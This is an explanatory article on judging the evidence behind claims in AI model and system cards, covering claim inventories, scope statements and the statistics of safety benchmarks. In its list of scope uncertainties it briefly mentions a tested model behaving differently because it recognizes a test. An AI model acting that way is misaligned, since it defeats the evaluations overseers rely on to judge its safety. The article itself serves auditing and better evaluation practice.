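# Reporting the strength of evidence behind claims in AI model cards and system cards

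## Claims, evidence and verdicts in AI technical reports

Companies that develop AI models publish technical reports about them, usually called model cards, system cards or risk reports. These reports describe what a model can do, how the company tested it, and why the company thinks it is safe to release. Each report contains many claims, and the strength of the evidence for them varies widely. A claim may rest on a large test that anyone can repeat, or on nothing more than the company's assurance.

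People who check these reports often give each claim a verdict, a single label such as "supported" or "unsubstantiated". The alternative is an evidence profile, which rates the evidence for one claim on several scales. A profile takes more work to write and read, and whether it is worth that work depends on how much information a single label leaves out.

### Model cards, system cards and risk reports

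Model cards came before system cards. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release a one- or two-page record with each trained model. At the time, developers documented their models little or not at all, and errors were discovered only after the models were in use. The paper cites the case of Joy Buolamwini, an MIT graduate student who found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face.

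The proposed card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (such as demographic groups or lighting conditions), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. Mitchell and colleagues wrote sample cards for two models, one that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. They cared most about breaking results down by group, so that a buyer could see whether the smile detector did worse on some ages or skin types.

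Small cards of this kind still appear. In November 2026 OpenAI published one for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), including Mitchell, welcomed it in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* as a rare move in a field that relies on a few opaque classifiers.

General-purpose language models fit the format less well than single-task models such as smile detectors, because a language model may face dozens of tests, each with its own prompts and scoring. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) point out in *EvalCards* that the original template gives no rule for tying each capability to a benchmark, a prompting method and a metric. The template also has no dedicated place for safety evaluations.

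Developers of the most capable models now mostly write system cards, which cover a model together with the safeguards around it. Some companies use "model card" for documents that others would call system cards. The difference between a model and a system can matter. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share one system card, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that they are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) assembled 22 model and system cards in September 2026. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, and the documents differed widely in how much space they gave to capability benchmarks, safety tests, model behavior and deployment decisions.

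A risk report uses such material to make an argument. Anthropic requires these reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks. They must explain how a model's capabilities, the ways it might cause harm and the protections in place fit together, and then give an overall level of risk. The two kinds of document rely on each other. The September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, refers readers to an August risk report for its conclusion about the risk from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend).

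Developers write nearly all of the text in these reports themselves, but outsiders occasionally contribute passages. The Opus 5.5 card contains a summary by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final version.

Mitchell and colleagues had several kinds of readers in mind: engineers, organizations choosing a product, policymakers, and people affected by a model's decisions. Lawmakers have since come to depend on developers' disclosures too. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes how this works under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. The law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and it gives government bodies the power to check. New York and Illinois have adopted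 similar frameworks.

### Descriptive and normative claims

A claim here is one assertion in a report, about a stated system under stated conditions, that evidence could support or undermine. Readers can easily overlook the conditions. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, the tests of the model's behavior as an agent ran without the extra safeguards that the company applies in production, so the results don't describe the system customers use.

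Claims are either descriptive or normative. A descriptive claim reports a result. For example, Anthropic reports in the Opus 5.5 card that the model scored slightly lower on election integrity than its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, but that the difference was within the margin of error. A normative claim is a judgment that a system is safe enough, below a threshold or adequately mitigated. In the same card's executive summary, Anthropic judges the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be "low".

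*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) offers a rule for distinguishing normative from descriptive claims in research papers. A claim is normative if it is used in the abstract, conclusion or policy implications to support a deployment decision, or to argue that a threshold has been crossed or that a mitigation is adequate. A benchmark score that isn't used in any of these ways is descriptive.

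The rule also applies to claims that make a model look more dangerous. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra states that the model meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability. That is a judgment about a threshold, and readers should ask the same questions about it as they would about a claim that a model falls below one.

The rule is awkward to apply to HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts. Vishwarupe and colleagues class the pass rate as normative because developers use it to argue that a model is safe. It seems clearer to separate two claims. "The model refuses 94% of these prompts" is descriptive, and rerunning the test could confirm it. Rerunning the test would not settle the normative claim that the model is therefore safe to release.

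In his reading of the Fable 5.2 card, Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's decision that the model falls short of the company's second biology threshold, and tentatively accepts the "low" rating for misalignment risk. He rejects the company's decision on a threshold for autonomy. Even on biology, he complains that nobody outside the company can tell what score would have triggered the threshold, a complaint that would stand even if all the measurements were accurate.

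### What a single verdict leaves out

In *From Claims to Compliance*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Mahule gave each of 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment a single grade. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and from 24 reports from HELM, a suite of language-model tests that began at Stanford. The three-point scale followed the approach of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body.

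Mahule found that 38.1% of the claims were well supported, 20.1% were unsubstantiated, and about 42% fell in between. Among safety claims, 26.3% were well supported and 28.1% were unsubstantiated.

Mahule also gives a range of 33.5% to 42.8% for the 38.1% figure, from a bootstrap, which resamples the data many times to see how much a figure varies. The range is about as wide as one would expect if the 412 claims were independent. But claims from the same card share an author, and probably the author's habits, so the real uncertainty may be somewhat larger.

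These numbers help show where the problems lie, but they are much less useful to someone assessing a particular claim. Suppose a regulator finds "unsubstantiated" next to the statement that a model rarely gives dangerous medical advice. The developer may have tested the model on only a dozen questions, or on thousands without publishing any of them. Perhaps only the developer has tested it, or the questions came from a medical licensing exam and have little to do with what patients ask. Each problem has a different remedy (more questions, publication, an outside tester, a new test), and the regulator cannot tell from the label which one to ask for.

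The same difficulty affects the totals. Mahule's percentages are compatible with two explanations of why safety claims fare worse. The first is secrecy. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an "evidential inversion", in which the highest-stakes claims have the least public evidence, partly because the prompts and test procedures can themselves be dangerous to release. The second is that safety claims are more often normative, and normative claims are harder to support with any test, public or private.

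Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, also at ICML 2026, is a smaller audit that recorded more about each claim. It scored 61 claims from 16 public documents, by 12 model developers, on six fields to assess whether a reader could validate each claim using only the information released alongside it. Just 21% were directly verifiable. The extra detail also let Chaudhury identify the main reasons for failure, which developers can act on: ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and missing access to what an evaluator would need. The 21% should not be compared with Mahule's 38.1%, because the two audits used different questions and documents.

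### Four dimensions of evidence

The reasons a claim can fall short sort reasonably well into four dimensions.

Statistical support is how strongly the amount and spread of the data rule out chance as an explanation of the result. Reproducibility is whether someone else could repeat the test and get the same result. Provenance covers who produced a result, which exact system they tested, and how the result reached the reader. A result is first-party if it comes from the system's developer and third-party if it comes from someone independent of the developer.

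Relevance is how well a test result bears on the conclusion drawn from it. The same score can be highly relevant to one claim and nearly irrelevant to another. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, offers a framework for working out which claims about a model the evidence supports. It concentrates on capability claims, where it is easy to assume a benchmark score measures more than it does.

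Three invented claims show that the dimensions come apart.

A developer reports that its model refuses 97.2% of harmful requests. The developer tested it on 50,000 requests drawn at random from real user conversations, so the margin of error is under 0.2 percentage points. The conversations are private, so the developer cannot publish them and nobody outside the company can run the test.

A developer reports that its model repairs 80% of faults in small programs. It has published the programs, the prompts, the scoring code and the model, so anyone with a suitable computer could repeat the test in an afternoon. But the test used only 20 programs, of which the model fixed 16, so the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is roughly 58% to 92%.

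The hacking claim is based on a test by an independent laboratory, which gives a model 2,000 multiple-choice questions about network security and publishes everything. The model gets 41% right, give or take about two points, and the developer concludes that it is below the threshold for dangerous hacking ability. But answering questions about security is different from breaking into a network, and a model that does badly on the questions might still break in if it has tools and many attempts.

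| Invented claim | Statistical support | Reproducibility | Provenance | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Strong | Weak | First-party | Strong |
| Bug-fixing | Weak | Strong | First-party | Strong |
| Hacking | Strong | Strong | Third-party | Weak |

All three claims could plausibly get the middle grade on a three-point scale. A reader who saw only that grade would have no reason to treat them differently, even though a longer list of programs would be enough to support the bug-fixing claim but would not strengthen the hacking claim.

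The dimensions are not fully independent. The refusal claim's "strong" rating for relevance depends on the developer's description of how it sampled the conversations, and because those conversations are private, outsiders can neither rerun the evaluation nor check that description. Recording the ratings separately still helps readers see which ones depend on trusting the developer.

### Evaluation Cards

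The largest working scheme with separate signals is Evaluation Cards, which the EvalEval Coalition released in June 2026. The coalition is a group of more than 500 people, from several sectors and disciplines, who work on evaluating the broader impact of AI systems. (Evaluation Cards is a different project from the similarly named EvalCards of Dhar and colleagues.)

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for what a report on an AI evaluation should contain. From 748 candidate papers on how to evaluate AI systems, the team kept the 52 that met its criteria, all from 2020 to 2025. It built the framework from 730 recommendations that two reviewers independently extracted from these papers. Between February and April 2026, the team also interviewed 12 people at nine organizations, including technical evaluators, AI engineers and policy staff, and used the interviews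 to refine its platform.

Four concerns kept coming up in the interviews, and each became a signal. Reproducibility is whether someone independent could rerun the test. Reporting completeness is how much of the information needed to interpret a result is documented. Provenance covers who reported the result and the known risks of the benchmark. Comparability is whether scores from different parties or setups can be fairly compared. Software computes all four signals from published records, without adding a grade, and presents them in one view for researchers and another in plainer language for policy readers.

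The database covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,955 results from 30 organizations. It leans toward English-language benchmarks and the largest models, because its sources do. Most of the results lack some detail needed to rerun them, and most come from a single party.

The four signals in Evaluation Cards cover two of the four dimensions above, reproducibility and provenance, but not statistical support or relevance. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the comparability signal ignores sampling variance, the variation in a score that comes from testing on a limited number of questions. The completeness score rises when a benchmark's documentation includes its purpose and limitations, whether or not the benchmark is relevant to the conclusion someone later draws from it.

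The scheme has no separate entry for Anthropic's judgment that the risk from misalignment is low, because its entries are scores, each tied to a model, a benchmark and a metric. The coalition treats every published evaluation as a claim, but these are descriptive claims in the terms used here. Readers who want to know how well the evidence supports Anthropic's judgment have to go back to the system card and the risk report.

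## Dividing a report into claims that can be assessed

System cards rarely list their claims, so people have to identify them before they can rate the evidence for each one. A typical paragraph mixes results with background and judgments, and a single sentence may contain several assertions that need different kinds of evidence. The first step is therefore to write out each claim separately and specify which system it is about and under what conditions it applies.

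### Claim inventories and scope statements

Vishwarupe and colleagues want authors to identify the claims themselves. Their proposal is for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, but it would need little change for system cards. Authors would submit a claim inventory, which lists every safety claim in the paper. For each claim, they would name the materials a reader needs to evaluate it and choose one of three tiers of disclosure for those materials. For a claim that a model refuses 94% of the prompts in HarmBench, the materials are the prompts, the procedure for judging answers, the scoring rubric and the exact model version. A full inventory might take several hours to write.

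Each claim also needs a scope statement, which covers four things:

- **The system tested.** This could be a checkpoint (one saved version of a model) from training, a launch candidate, a version with its refusals relaxed, or the production configuration.
- **The environment.** The test may have run offline, in live deployment, or in a protected environment alongside it.
- **The components present.** These include monitoring, scoring, escalation to a human, and elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and tuning that testers use to draw out a model's best performance.
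- **The remaining uncertainty.** Examples are the error rate of an AI model that judges the answers, and the chance that the tested model behaves differently because it recognizes a test.

A claim without an adequate scope statement counts as "scope-limited", however openly the authors share their evidence.

### An invented inventory

To illustrate the format, Vishwarupe and colleagues made up a paper about a model called Frontier-7B. It concerns uplift, meaning how much the model would help someone trying to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The inventory has three claims:

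- **C1:** After safety training, the model does not exceed a danger threshold, CCL-3, on 2,400 internal test prompts.
- **C2:** The training changes the refusal rate on a public set of CBRN prompts from 71% to 94%.
- **C3:** Ninety days of monitoring in deployment suggest no escalation in incidents.

Under their rule for separating normative from descriptive claims, C1 is normative because it places the model below a threshold. C2 is descriptive unless the invented authors use it as a reason for release. They offer C3 only as context and state that it does not justify release.

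According to C1's scope statement, the testers used launch candidate 3.2.1 offline, with its refusals relaxed and its other safeguards off. They put the questions to the model directly, without the software that would let it work as an agent. They did not measure how the test differs from real use or check whether the model recognized that it was being tested. An invented review panel accepts C1 within this scope but notes that the claim does not cover use as an agent.

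The example contains some mistakes that an inventory should help readers catch. C2 was originally worded to claim that training "reduces" the refusal rate, but the rate rises. The scope statement lists the judge's error rate as not estimated, yet the panel reports that the judge disagreed with most human raters on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample.

A larger problem is that none of the three claims tests the assertion in the invented paper's title, that refusal training brought uplift below the threshold. C1 doesn't compare the model with one that had no refusal training, and the testers had relaxed the refusals before measuring. C2 compares the model before and after training, but it counts refusals, not uplift. An inventory should start with the title and summary, because those are the claims other people will repeat.

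### Locating a benchmark score

A benchmark score needs a more precise identifier than a scope statement provides. In Evaluation Cards, Reuel and colleagues give every score a five-level path, and their example is the statement "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH".

| Level | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A named collection that presents several benchmarks together | Artificial Analysis |
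| Benchmark | One test with its own data and scoring | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced math |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The short version of the statement leaves many details unspecified. Three organizations have reported MATH-500 scores for GPT-5, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. The 99.4% in the example is higher than all of them, perhaps because it comes from one split or a different model setting.

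The path describes only the test, so the model needs a separate label, and an imprecise label can mislead. Hugging Face reports a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, while Arcadia Impact reports 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two scores may be for different models.

Evaluation Cards uses software to divide reports. For example, one HELM record contains a mean score of 0.634 for GPT-4o and the five benchmark scores used to calculate it. The software splits the record into six results and marks the mean as a summary, which keeps it out of wider leaderboards and averages.

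Software makes mistakes even in this fairly mechanical matching task. When Reuel and colleagues checked samples by hand, the software had matched 98.3% of model names correctly, but only 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. They had refined the matching rules on the same data, so the software may do worse on new records.

### How far readers agree on the list

Prose is harder than tables of scores to divide into claims, and two readers of the same report can list quite different claims. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) provides some numbers on this. It examined whether developers had tested the features they presented as new in technical reports for open-weight models, which anyone can download.

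Türkoğlu started from the reports linked in the documentation of Hugging Face's Transformers software library. Of these, 64 were eligible because they named the model in the title or abstract, dated from 2020 or later, and were not about a single component. Türkoğlu drew 40 of them at random, stratified by year, and counted a statement as a novelty claim if the authors presented something as new in the abstract, the introduction or the list of contributions.

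Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read every report separately with the same instructions. They had to support each claim with a verbatim quotation and a page number, and a script removed any claim whose quotation it could not find. Both models listed 51 claims, and another 53 were on only one model's list. A third model, Grok 4.7, settled those 53 cases and the disagreements about evidence. This left 73 claims about architecture or training, from 28 reports. The other 12 reports made none.

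The two models agreed more on how to rate claims than on which claims there were. They gave the evidence the same rating for 78% of the 51 claims they both identified (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.67). No human has checked the coding yet, so some mismatches may be errors rather than reasonable differences in judgment.

People do fairly well at the narrower task of identifying which sentences contain claims. In *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026), three annotators did this for 60 sentences from research papers, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement. They had more trouble working out what complex sentences claimed. For example, each annotator gave a different label to a sentence about how well two kinds of information complement each other.

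How reports are divided also affects the totals. In Türkoğlu's study, 19 of the 73 claims (26%) came with a controlled comparison, which tests a model with and without the new feature while holding its size, data and amount of training fixed. Counted by report, 11 of the 28 (39%) included such a comparison for at least one claim, but only 4 (14%) did so for every claim.

In reports from 2025, 3 of 27 claims had a controlled test. Nine of the 27, none with a controlled test, came from a single report on the model LongCat-Flash. If the coders had grouped those nine claims into three, the share for 2025 would have risen from 11% to 14% with no change in the evidence. Anyone who publishes ratings should also publish the list of claims, with the quotation and page for each, as Türkoğlu did.

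### Compound sentences

Sentences that make several claims at once are a common source of error. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes how automated fact-checking models that treat such a sentence as one unit tend to label all of it as supported when the evidence covers only part of it. Human readers probably tend to make the same mistake.

Suppose a system card contains this invented sentence:

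> Thanks to new safety training, Model B refuses more harmful requests than Model A while remaining just as helpful, and it is safe for general release.

Suppose also that the card gives refusal rates of 96% for Model B and 88% for Model A. The sentence makes at least four claims, and these figures support the most concrete one but give little support to the rest.

| Claim | Kind | Evidence it needs |
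|---|---|---|
| 1. Model B refuses a larger share of harmful requests than Model A | Descriptive | Both models' answers to the same requests, scored the same way |
| 2. The new safety training caused the increase | Descriptive | Model B with and without the training, all else equal |
| 3. Model B is as helpful as Model A | Descriptive | A helpfulness test of both models, and a stated margin for "as helpful" |
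| 4. Model B is safe for general release | Normative | A standard for "safe", and evidence on every risk it covers |

The second claim is the easiest to miss because it rests on the words "thanks to". Developers often leave this kind of claim untested. For 20 of the 73 claims in Türkoğlu's study, the developers made a comparison, but other things changed at the same time, so it could show which model did better but not why.

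*CREDENCE* (2026) gives four checks for dividing a sentence into claims. Each claim should contain at most one verifiable assertion, the claims together should cover the whole sentence, everything named in the sentence should appear in at least one claim, and no two claims should be near-duplicates.

The table does well on these checks, but it doesn't capture the word "while", which implies that Model B has both properties at once. If the developer measured refusals under one system prompt and helpfulness under another, claims 1 and 3 could both be true even though no single version of Model B was both as cautious and as helpful as the sentence implies. Requiring the same scope statement for both claims would fix this.

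A report can be divided almost indefinitely, so readers need a rule for when to stop. Ye, Liang and colleagues (2026) offer a good one for quantum software in *When "A Beats B" Needs Evidence*. Before giving any verdict, they fill in a "claim card" that specifies the problem, the two things compared, the relation between them and the metric. They split a statement into several records only if its parts involve different pairs, metrics, scopes or rules for deciding the outcome. For AI reports, this amounts to splitting a sentence only when its parts need different evidence.

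Ye and colleagues examined 455 comparative claims in 119 papers and found only 8 with enough matched evidence to check the original comparison. Two held up, two did not, and four remained unresolved.

### Scores placed side by side

Developers also make claims without writing them out, for example by printing a new model's score next to a competitor's and letting readers draw the conclusion. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared six model cards from one publisher and found that three made the same kind of claim in prose, two made it with adjacent scores, and one made it only in a table cell.

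A reader who lists an implied claim has to word it, and should mark it as implied so that nobody mistakes the wording for the developer's. The fairest wording is a modest one, such as "Model B scored higher than Model A on this test". Saying that Model B is better in general adds a claim that the developer may not have meant to make.

Even the modest reading depends on the two scores being comparable. In 22 of the 40 reports in Türkoğlu's sample, some or all of the comparison scores were copied from other reports, so scores in neighboring columns may come from different test setups.

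### From the tested version to the deployed one

A claim can also come to refer to a different model, without being reworded, when a developer tests one version and then serves another under the same name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) gives the example of "deepseek-chat", a name that DeepSeek's customers use to call its model. Over nineteen months, that name referred to ten documented releases, so a score for "deepseek-chat" means little without a date.

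Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their models. Only Anthropic named the exact version it had tested, and it did so only partly. Some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Taking the highest figure is a sensible precaution when assessing how dangerous a model could be, but that figure may not describe the version that customers use.

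OpenAI's card for GPT-5 reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can request a dated version, "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the card does not link that version to the results. None of the nine companies lets outsiders confirm that the model they are using is the one in the published evaluation. Even if the model stays the same, the company can change its behavior by editing the system prompt or the filters around it.

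Developers can fix this by writing two claims, one about the version they tested and one stating that the deployed version behaves the same way. The second needs its own evidence. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that developers can often reuse task definitions and scoring procedures after an update, but that claims about a model's outputs need new evidence if the tested build has changed materially. The invented sentence about Model B therefore relies on an unstated fifth claim, that the Model B on general release behaves like the one the developer tested. The claim that the model is safe to release depends on this.

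## Rating statistical support

Statistical support is the easiest of the four dimensions to rate, because much of the work is arithmetic. A reader needs to know how many items the test had, how many times the model attempted each one, how much the results varied, what the developer compared them with, and how large a difference would matter. Developers often leave out at least one of these.

### The uncertainty in a single score

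Suppose a model refuses 470 of 500 harmful prompts, or 94%. With another 500 prompts of the same kind, the score would probably come out slightly different. The standard error measures how much scores typically vary from one such sample to the next. For a proportion p measured on n independent items, it is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 94% on 500 prompts, the standard error is √(0.94 × 0.06 / 500) = 0.0106, or about 1.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, so the result is 94% plus or minus about 2 percentage points. Halving the width of that interval would require four times as many prompts.

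*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions with every score. If a developer leaves out the standard error, readers can work out a rough one from the score and the number of questions, but not from the score alone.

The formula is an approximation that works badly for small tests and for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model passes all 20 items on a test, for example, the formula gives a standard error of zero. The earlier interval of 58% to 92%, for the model that repaired 16 of 20 programs, comes from Wilson's method, which works better for small samples. The simple formula would have given 62% to 98%.

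Error bars account for chance variation but not for the effects of how a model is scored. While studying compressed models, Singh changed the rule that software used to extract a model's final answer from its output. The model's score on a set of math problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%, although its output was the same.

### One benchmark, or questions of that kind

The calculation above treats the 500 prompts as a sample from a much larger supply, which is right for some claims but not for others. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. It distinguishes two quantities that a single score can stand for. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, and "generalized accuracy" is performance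 on all the questions that could have been in it.

The estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy may be the same number, but their uncertainty differs. If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, a single run measures its benchmark accuracy exactly. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain, because a different set of questions might have been easier or harder.

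Keller and colleagues illustrated the distinction with results from 22 models on three benchmarks. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The same data might therefore support "Model A beats Model B on this science benchmark" but not "Model A is better at science questions of this kind".

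Safety claims are nearly always about generalized accuracy. Nobody is especially interested in whether a model refuses these particular 500 prompts.

Keller and colleagues favor a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. It gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but requires more assumptions about the data. The simple formula is still valid for generalized accuracy if the questions are independent, so it is adequate for most readers of system cards.

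### Related items

Benchmark items often aren't independent. A reading test may ask ten questions about one passage, and a safety test may contain ten rewordings of one harmful request. A model that answers one rewording will probably answer others, so the ten prompts provide less information than ten unrelated requests.

The usual correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of items in a group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives a rough effective sample size. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that even a weak correlation matters. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 500 prompts would then be equivalent to about 263 independent ones, and the interval would widen from about ±2.1 points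 to ±2.9.

Miller measured how accounting for grouped questions changes the standard error on real benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, it barely changed. Readers can't tell from a score alone how much grouping affects the standard error, so a developer should report the number of groups as well as the number of items.

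### Repeated runs

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model can get a question right once and wrong the next time. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluation results, notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

Asking each question several times reduces this noise, but only up to a point. If a test has n questions and the model answers each one K times:

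variance of the score = (variance between questions + variance within questions / K) / n

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Repeating each question reduces only the within-question part of the variance. In Miller's example, question difficulty is spread evenly from trivial to impossible. Sampling two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance by a third, and sampling four reduces it by half, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

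Counting 500 prompts asked five times each as 2,500 items is a common mistake. It gives an interval of 0.9 points on each side, which is correct only if the model is equally likely to refuse every prompt. Intervals that are too narrow seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If so, the correct intervals would be roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as those reported.

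Developers also need to say what they are counting. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The 95% interval for that rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. Users receive individual responses, so the rate per response matters more to them, but readers cannot calculate it from the card.

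Repeated runs can also show whether failures are predictable. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a study in which researchers ran 14 models five times on each task. One agent might always fail the same 30% of tasks, while another fails any given task 30% of the time. Their accuracy is the same, but a developer can fix or block a known set of failures much more easily than failures that change from run to run.

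None of this shows what would happen if the developer trained the model again. Training a large model twice is expensive, and only four of the 40 technical reports in Türkoğlu's sample reported more than one training run or any measure of spread. The omission matters most for claims that a particular method caused an improvement. Singh compared two ways of compressing a model, varying only the random sample of text used to calibrate them. In five of eight combinations of model and benchmark, changing the sample changed which method performed better.

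### Comparing two models item by item

Suppose an older model refused 92% of the same 500 prompts, against 94% for the new one. If the two scores came from separate sets of prompts, the standard error of the difference would be:

SE of difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

This gives 1.6 points. The new model's lead is 2 points, with an interval from −1.2 to +5.2, so it could easily be chance.

But both models answered the same prompts, and most of the uncertainty in each score comes from which prompts happened to be in the test. An unusually hard set would have lowered both scores. Comparing the models prompt by prompt removes much of this shared variation.

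Imagine that the results break down like this:

| | Old model refuses | Old model answers |
|---|---|---|
| **New model refuses** | 455 | 15 |
| **New model answers** | 5 | 25 |

The models disagree on only 20 prompts, or 4%, and the new model does better on 15 of them. The paired standard error depends on the share of items on which the models disagree, d, and on the difference between their scores, D:

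paired SE = √((d − D²) / n)

This comes to √((0.04 − 0.0004) / 500), or 0.9 points, so the interval for the lead now runs from 0.3 to 3.7 points. The scores haven't changed, but there is now reasonable evidence that the new model refuses more.

Miller recommends paired comparisons wherever they are practical, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. But outsiders can make them only if the developer publishes the result for each question, or at least the number of questions on which the two models' results differ. A reader who has only the two percentages should use the wider, unpaired interval.

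Even a paired comparison needs about 1,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points, under assumptions that Miller considers reasonable. HarmBench has only 400 prompts, and AdvBench, another widely used set, has 520.

The number of comparisons matters too. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) analyzes six models on 1,497 shared questions and argues that claims about their ranking must account for both the models answering the same questions and the number of model pairs (15 for six models). At the usual 5% threshold, a system card that compares two equally good models on 40 benchmarks will show about two "significant" differences by chance.

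### "No failures found"

Safety reports often state that a test found no failures. The standard error isn't useful in that case, because its formula gives zero. Readers can instead ask how high the true failure rate could be before finding no failures would be surprising.

If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

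(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 / n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The true failure rate could therefore still be as high as 1% after 300 trials with no failures, or 0.125% after 2,400. At a rate of 0.125%, a service that received a million such requests a day would fail 1,250 times a day.

Kaur calculates how often a test would miss a problem completely. The smallest test below is the size of AdvBench, and the middle one is the size of the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined.

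| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 520 trials | In 2,100 trials | In 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

Clean results are strong evidence against common failures but very weak evidence against rare ones. Kaur uses this to argue that safety benchmarks have value but don't justify complacency. Even a very low rate of catastrophic harm would be unacceptable, so a larger benchmark may never be enough, and developers need other kinds of evidence.

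The 3/n limit assumes that the trials are independent and representative of the use the claim is about. If the prompts are related, the limit should be higher, just as an ordinary interval should be wider. Unrepresentative prompts can make the limit meaningless. If a model fails only on requests in a language that the test leaves out, even a million trials without a failure give no information about how often it will fail in use.

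Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real chatbot queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries, so the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use. They may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

Developers can also easily overcount trials. An expert who sends a model 100 messages, adapting each one to the last reply, has made one attempt to break its safeguards. If a developer reports that testers sent 3,000 messages without success, but those messages made up only 30 separate attempts, the upper limit on the success rate per attempt is about 10%, not 0.1%.

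Finally, a test can only count the failures it detects. When a study reports no harmful events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, suggests asking how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients were studied and for how long. In AI safety tests, another model often checks for failures. If it catches only 80% of them, the upper limit on the failure rate after 300 trials with no detected failures rises from 1% to 1.25%.

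### "Comparable to the previous model"

Developers often describe a new model as comparable to the last one because the difference between their scores was not statistically significant. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* calls this a fundamental misinterpretation. A non-significant result means that the test did not find good evidence of a difference. There may be no difference, or the test may have been too small to detect one.

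Suppose an old model refuses 95 of 100 harmful prompts, and a new one refuses 92 of another 100. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 4. The difference isn't significant, but the new model could be much worse. A smaller test would be even less likely to show a significant difference, so a developer that treated non-significance as proof of equality could reach that conclusion most easily by testing very few prompts.

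Likewise, Anthropic's statement that Opus 5.5's lower score on election integrity was within the margin of error fairly describes the result but doesn't establish that the two models are equally good.

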